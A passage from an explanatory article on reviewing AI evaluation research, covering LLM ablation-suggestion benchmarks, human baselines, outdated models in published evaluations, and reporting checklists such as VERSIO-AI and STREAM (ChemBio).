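| What the model reads | The paper up to the end of its method section | The whole submission |
| What it may suggest | Up to five ablations | Up to two ablations |
| Answer key | The ablations in the full paper | The ablations that reviewers asked for |
| Share of the answer key that GPT-5.4 found | 52% | 37% |
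| Share of GPT-5.4's suggestions that matched | 35% | 31% |

Three language models judge each answer by majority vote. A suggestion counts as a match if it changes the same component in a compatible way. Each judge sees the items in a different order, and on the proposing task the judges aren't told which list came from the paper. Their agreement with human graders was moderate, with a kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

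GPT-5.4 did best of the models tested, finding 45% of the answer key on average across the two tasks. The main score, *F1*, combines the share of the answer key found (recall, $R$) with the share of suggestions that matched (precision, $P$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-5.4 averaged an F1 of 0.35, but even a very good model couldn't always reach 1. The typical paper in the proposing task has three ablations. A model that makes five suggestions and matches each ablation with one of them has 100% recall but only 60% precision, so its F1 is 0.75. The models tended to make a fixed number of suggestions regardless of the paper, which lowered their precision.

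#### The doctoral students

For a human baseline, Abramovich and Chechik recruited 15 doctoral students in machine learning. Each chose an unfamiliar paper, spent about an hour on it and proposed up to five ablations. The researchers then excluded five of the 15 because their answers didn't show a clear understanding of the task or the paper. Some had proposed general experiments, for example, or left placeholder text in the form. The other ten scored 0.66 on average, compared with 0.43 for the best model on the same papers. (The main text names this model as GPT-5.4, and the appendix names it as Qwen 3.5.)

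The exclusions could account for nearly all of the gap. If the five excluded students had scored zero, the average for all 15 would have been 0.44. That is the worst case, since some of them might have earned partial credit and the model might have scored differently on their papers. But a model that proposed a general experiment instead of an ablation lost points, while a student who did the same could be left out of the average. So the comparison is good evidence that students who understand the task beat the model, but weak evidence about doctoral students in general. The fact that a third of the students didn't manage the task is also notable.

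The students only proposed ablations. Nobody measured how well people find missing ablations, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The answer key for that task also contains only the ablations a few reviewers asked for, so a good suggestion that none of them thought of counts as wrong.

Abramovich and Chechik checked whether suggested ablations that don't appear in a paper are still valuable. Of 105 suggestions from GPT-5.4, 58 matched an ablation in the paper. Only 7 of the other 47 were valuable, and counting them would raise the share of useful suggestions from 55% to 62%.

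#### Typical mistakes

The models were much better at suggesting components to remove than replacements for them, although 59% of the ablations in the papers were changes rather than removals. Suggesting a sensible replacement requires detailed knowledge of the method. The changes the models suggested were often different values for some setting, which wouldn't test the paper's main idea.

The models also suggested experiments that the researchers had already run. One paper on speeding up document retrieval included a test of different cache sizes, but both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.5 listed it as missing. A reviewer who uses a language model to find missing experiments should search the paper for each suggested experiment before passing the suggestion on.

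An AI review can also list many small problems and miss a fatal one. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 82 tasks typical of a research intern's work. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, in which the trailing decimal digits of all the results are identical. Of 16 combinations of model and harness, only Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed. Most of the others criticised minor problems with reproducibility instead.

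Opus 4.7 missed the fabrication in the two other harnesses, including the one where it scored 68.3% overall, the highest of any combination. One task is too little to show whether Claude Code helped or the result was luck. Either way, an AI review that raises no serious objection is poor evidence that the paper has no serious problem.

### Old models and conclusions about "AI"

A reviewer who looks only for exaggerated abilities will miss understated ones. Suppose researchers test a cheap, older model on some medical cases, find that it does badly, and conclude that "AI fails at diagnosis". They have shown only that one model failed with one set of instructions and tools. A better model, or the same model with better elicitation, might have succeeded.

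In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) set out to measure how far the models in published evaluations trail the best ones. They identified 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. A language model extracted most of the details from titles and abstracts, because there were too many papers to code by hand.

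Gringras and Salahshoor compared models using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, and only differences between scores are meaningful. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, which is 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 142.0. A paper's gap is the score of the best publicly available model on the day of the test minus the score of the best model the paper tested. Among the 12,668 papers for which they could calculate it, the median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the difference between those two Claude models.

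#### The missing test dates

Calculating the gap requires knowing when the test took place, and most papers don't give a date. Gringras and Salahshoor found one in 18.4% of the 4,757 papers whose full text they could check. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

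| Papers | Assumed delay where no date was stated | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| All with a calculable gap | None | 14.84 |
| All with a calculable gap | 180 days | 10.45 |
| All with a calculable gap | 365 days | 3.83 |
| 746 with a stated date | Not needed | 3.52 |

A longer assumed delay shrinks the gap because fewer of the newer models had been released by the assumed test date. The gap of 3.52 among papers with stated test dates may not be the true gap for all papers, and the 180-day assumption may not explain the whole difference, because papers that state dates may differ in other ways. For example, 28% of medical papers state the date, compared with 5% of programming papers, and researchers careful enough to record the date may also choose newer models.

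An ablation could separate these explanations. Someone could ignore the stated dates of the 746 papers, apply the 180-day rule to them and recalculate the gap. If the median rose to about 10, the rule would account for most of the difference. If it stayed near 3.5, the papers with stated dates did test better models.

Papers that say only "ChatGPT" cause a similar problem. The main analysis treats this as a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023. Choosing the likely model by date instead lowers the median gap to 9.01. The gap stays above zero under every assumption, so the finding that most papers test models behind the best available is much more secure than the estimate of how far behind those models are.

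#### What the gap means for a conclusion

Testing an old model is mainly a problem for negative conclusions. If GPT-4 passed some test in 2024, the conclusion that AI can pass it still holds in 2026. If GPT-4 failed, that is only weak evidence about the models available now. The gap between tested and current models is also larger for a reader than the table shows, because better models come out after the test and before someone reads the paper.

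Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval: 47% to 58%) state their conclusions about AI or language models as a class. The full papers often also omit details that would help a reader narrow those conclusions. Of 524 papers that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, only 111 disclosed in the full text whether it was on.

None of this shows that the papers' conclusions are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with better models. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use models further behind the best than papers with positive ones, but they found no clear difference (the estimate was −0.29 points, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20). So their evidence doesn't support dismissing negative results in general as a product of old models.

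A reviewer can usually correct an overly general claim without an experiment, by naming the model and setup that were tested. For example, "AI fails at diagnosis" becomes "GPT-4o mini, without tools or web search, failed at diagnosis".

### Written standards

Reviewers would have less to reconstruct if researchers routinely reported these details. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for papers that test an existing language model. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that most papers could cover all three in about two sentences. The core items describe the system under test, so a paper could satisfy them without any baseline.

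*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for the reports that AI companies publish about their models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, a company that has no human baseline should explain why and provide another point of comparison. Reports should also include results from ablations or alternative test conditions, the number of runs, and a measure of uncertainty. Companies should state which results would have proved their conclusion wrong and whether they wrote these down in advance.

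A change to a benchmark can make an old baseline useless, so companies need to document these changes as well. For its report on o3, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. As a result, readers can't compare o3's result with scores on the original version.

Publishing some details could help people misuse a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that companies leave these details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The independent body can then check the comparison, but other readers have to trust the result.

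Gringras and Salahshoor describe two other checklists for related kinds of research. REFORMS, from a group of 19 researchers, has 32 items for science that uses machine learning. The second has eight items, including baseline models, for software engineering research that uses language models.

Enforcement is the weak point. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets outsiders grade a company's report, but a low grade carries no penalty beyond embarrassment. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that journals add the core items of the VERSIO-AI checklist to their submission forms, that reviewers check whether the tested setup supports the conclusion, and that funders make disclosure a condition of their grants. These are proposals, and the checklist was still open for comment in September 2026.

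A checklist couldn't replace the six steps even if it were perfectly enforced. *STREAM (ChemBio)* explicitly covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, so a company could get credit for fully describing a weak baseline. The Clausewise developers could have ticked a box for baselines twice, for the earlier agent and for the lawyers, without running the comparison that tests their claim about planning.

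### What a reviewer can reasonably ask for

Reviewers can always ask for another baseline. Nearly half of the ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025 received at least one review that mentioned ablations. Abramovich and Chechik checked 50 papers whose reviewers had suggested specific ablations, and in 41 of them the researchers had accepted the suggestions. This is some evidence that the suggestions were sensible, but researchers who want their paper accepted have a strong reason to run whatever a reviewer asks for, even if it isn't useful.

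A reviewer should request a baseline or ablation only if they can name the rival explanation it would test and a plausible result that would change the conclusion. Long lists of requests also make false findings more likely. If 20 components have no effect and a researcher tests each one independently at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter.

An ablation that needs no retraining may take an afternoon, while one that requires retraining a large model could cost more than the original project. The more expensive the experiment, the stronger the case for requesting narrower wording instead, unless the broad claim is the reason the paper is worth publishing.

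The same goes for demands to test the latest model. Companies release new models every few weeks or months, so a paper could be out of date again by the end of each round of review. It is fairer to ask researchers to test the best model available at the time, or to limit their conclusions to the model they used, which they can easily name in the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor warn that groups that can't afford the best models may be left testing older ones. If reviewers rejected all such papers, only well-funded laboratories could publish evaluations.

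An academic group can't remove a layer from a company's closed model, retrain it, or search its training data for leaked questions, whatever the group's budget. It can withhold part of a question, swap the harness, or write new questions after the model's release, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for these checks. The company can do all of these things, so a reviewer can expect more from its own report than from an outside group's paper on the same model.

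Researchers are responsible for supporting their claims, but they can meet that responsibility by claiming less. If the Clausewise developers accept the corrected sentence, the reviewer no longer has grounds to insist on 420 more questions. The reviewer may still think a 6-point difference that could be due to chance isn't worth publishing, but should then give that as the reason instead of asking for another baseline.
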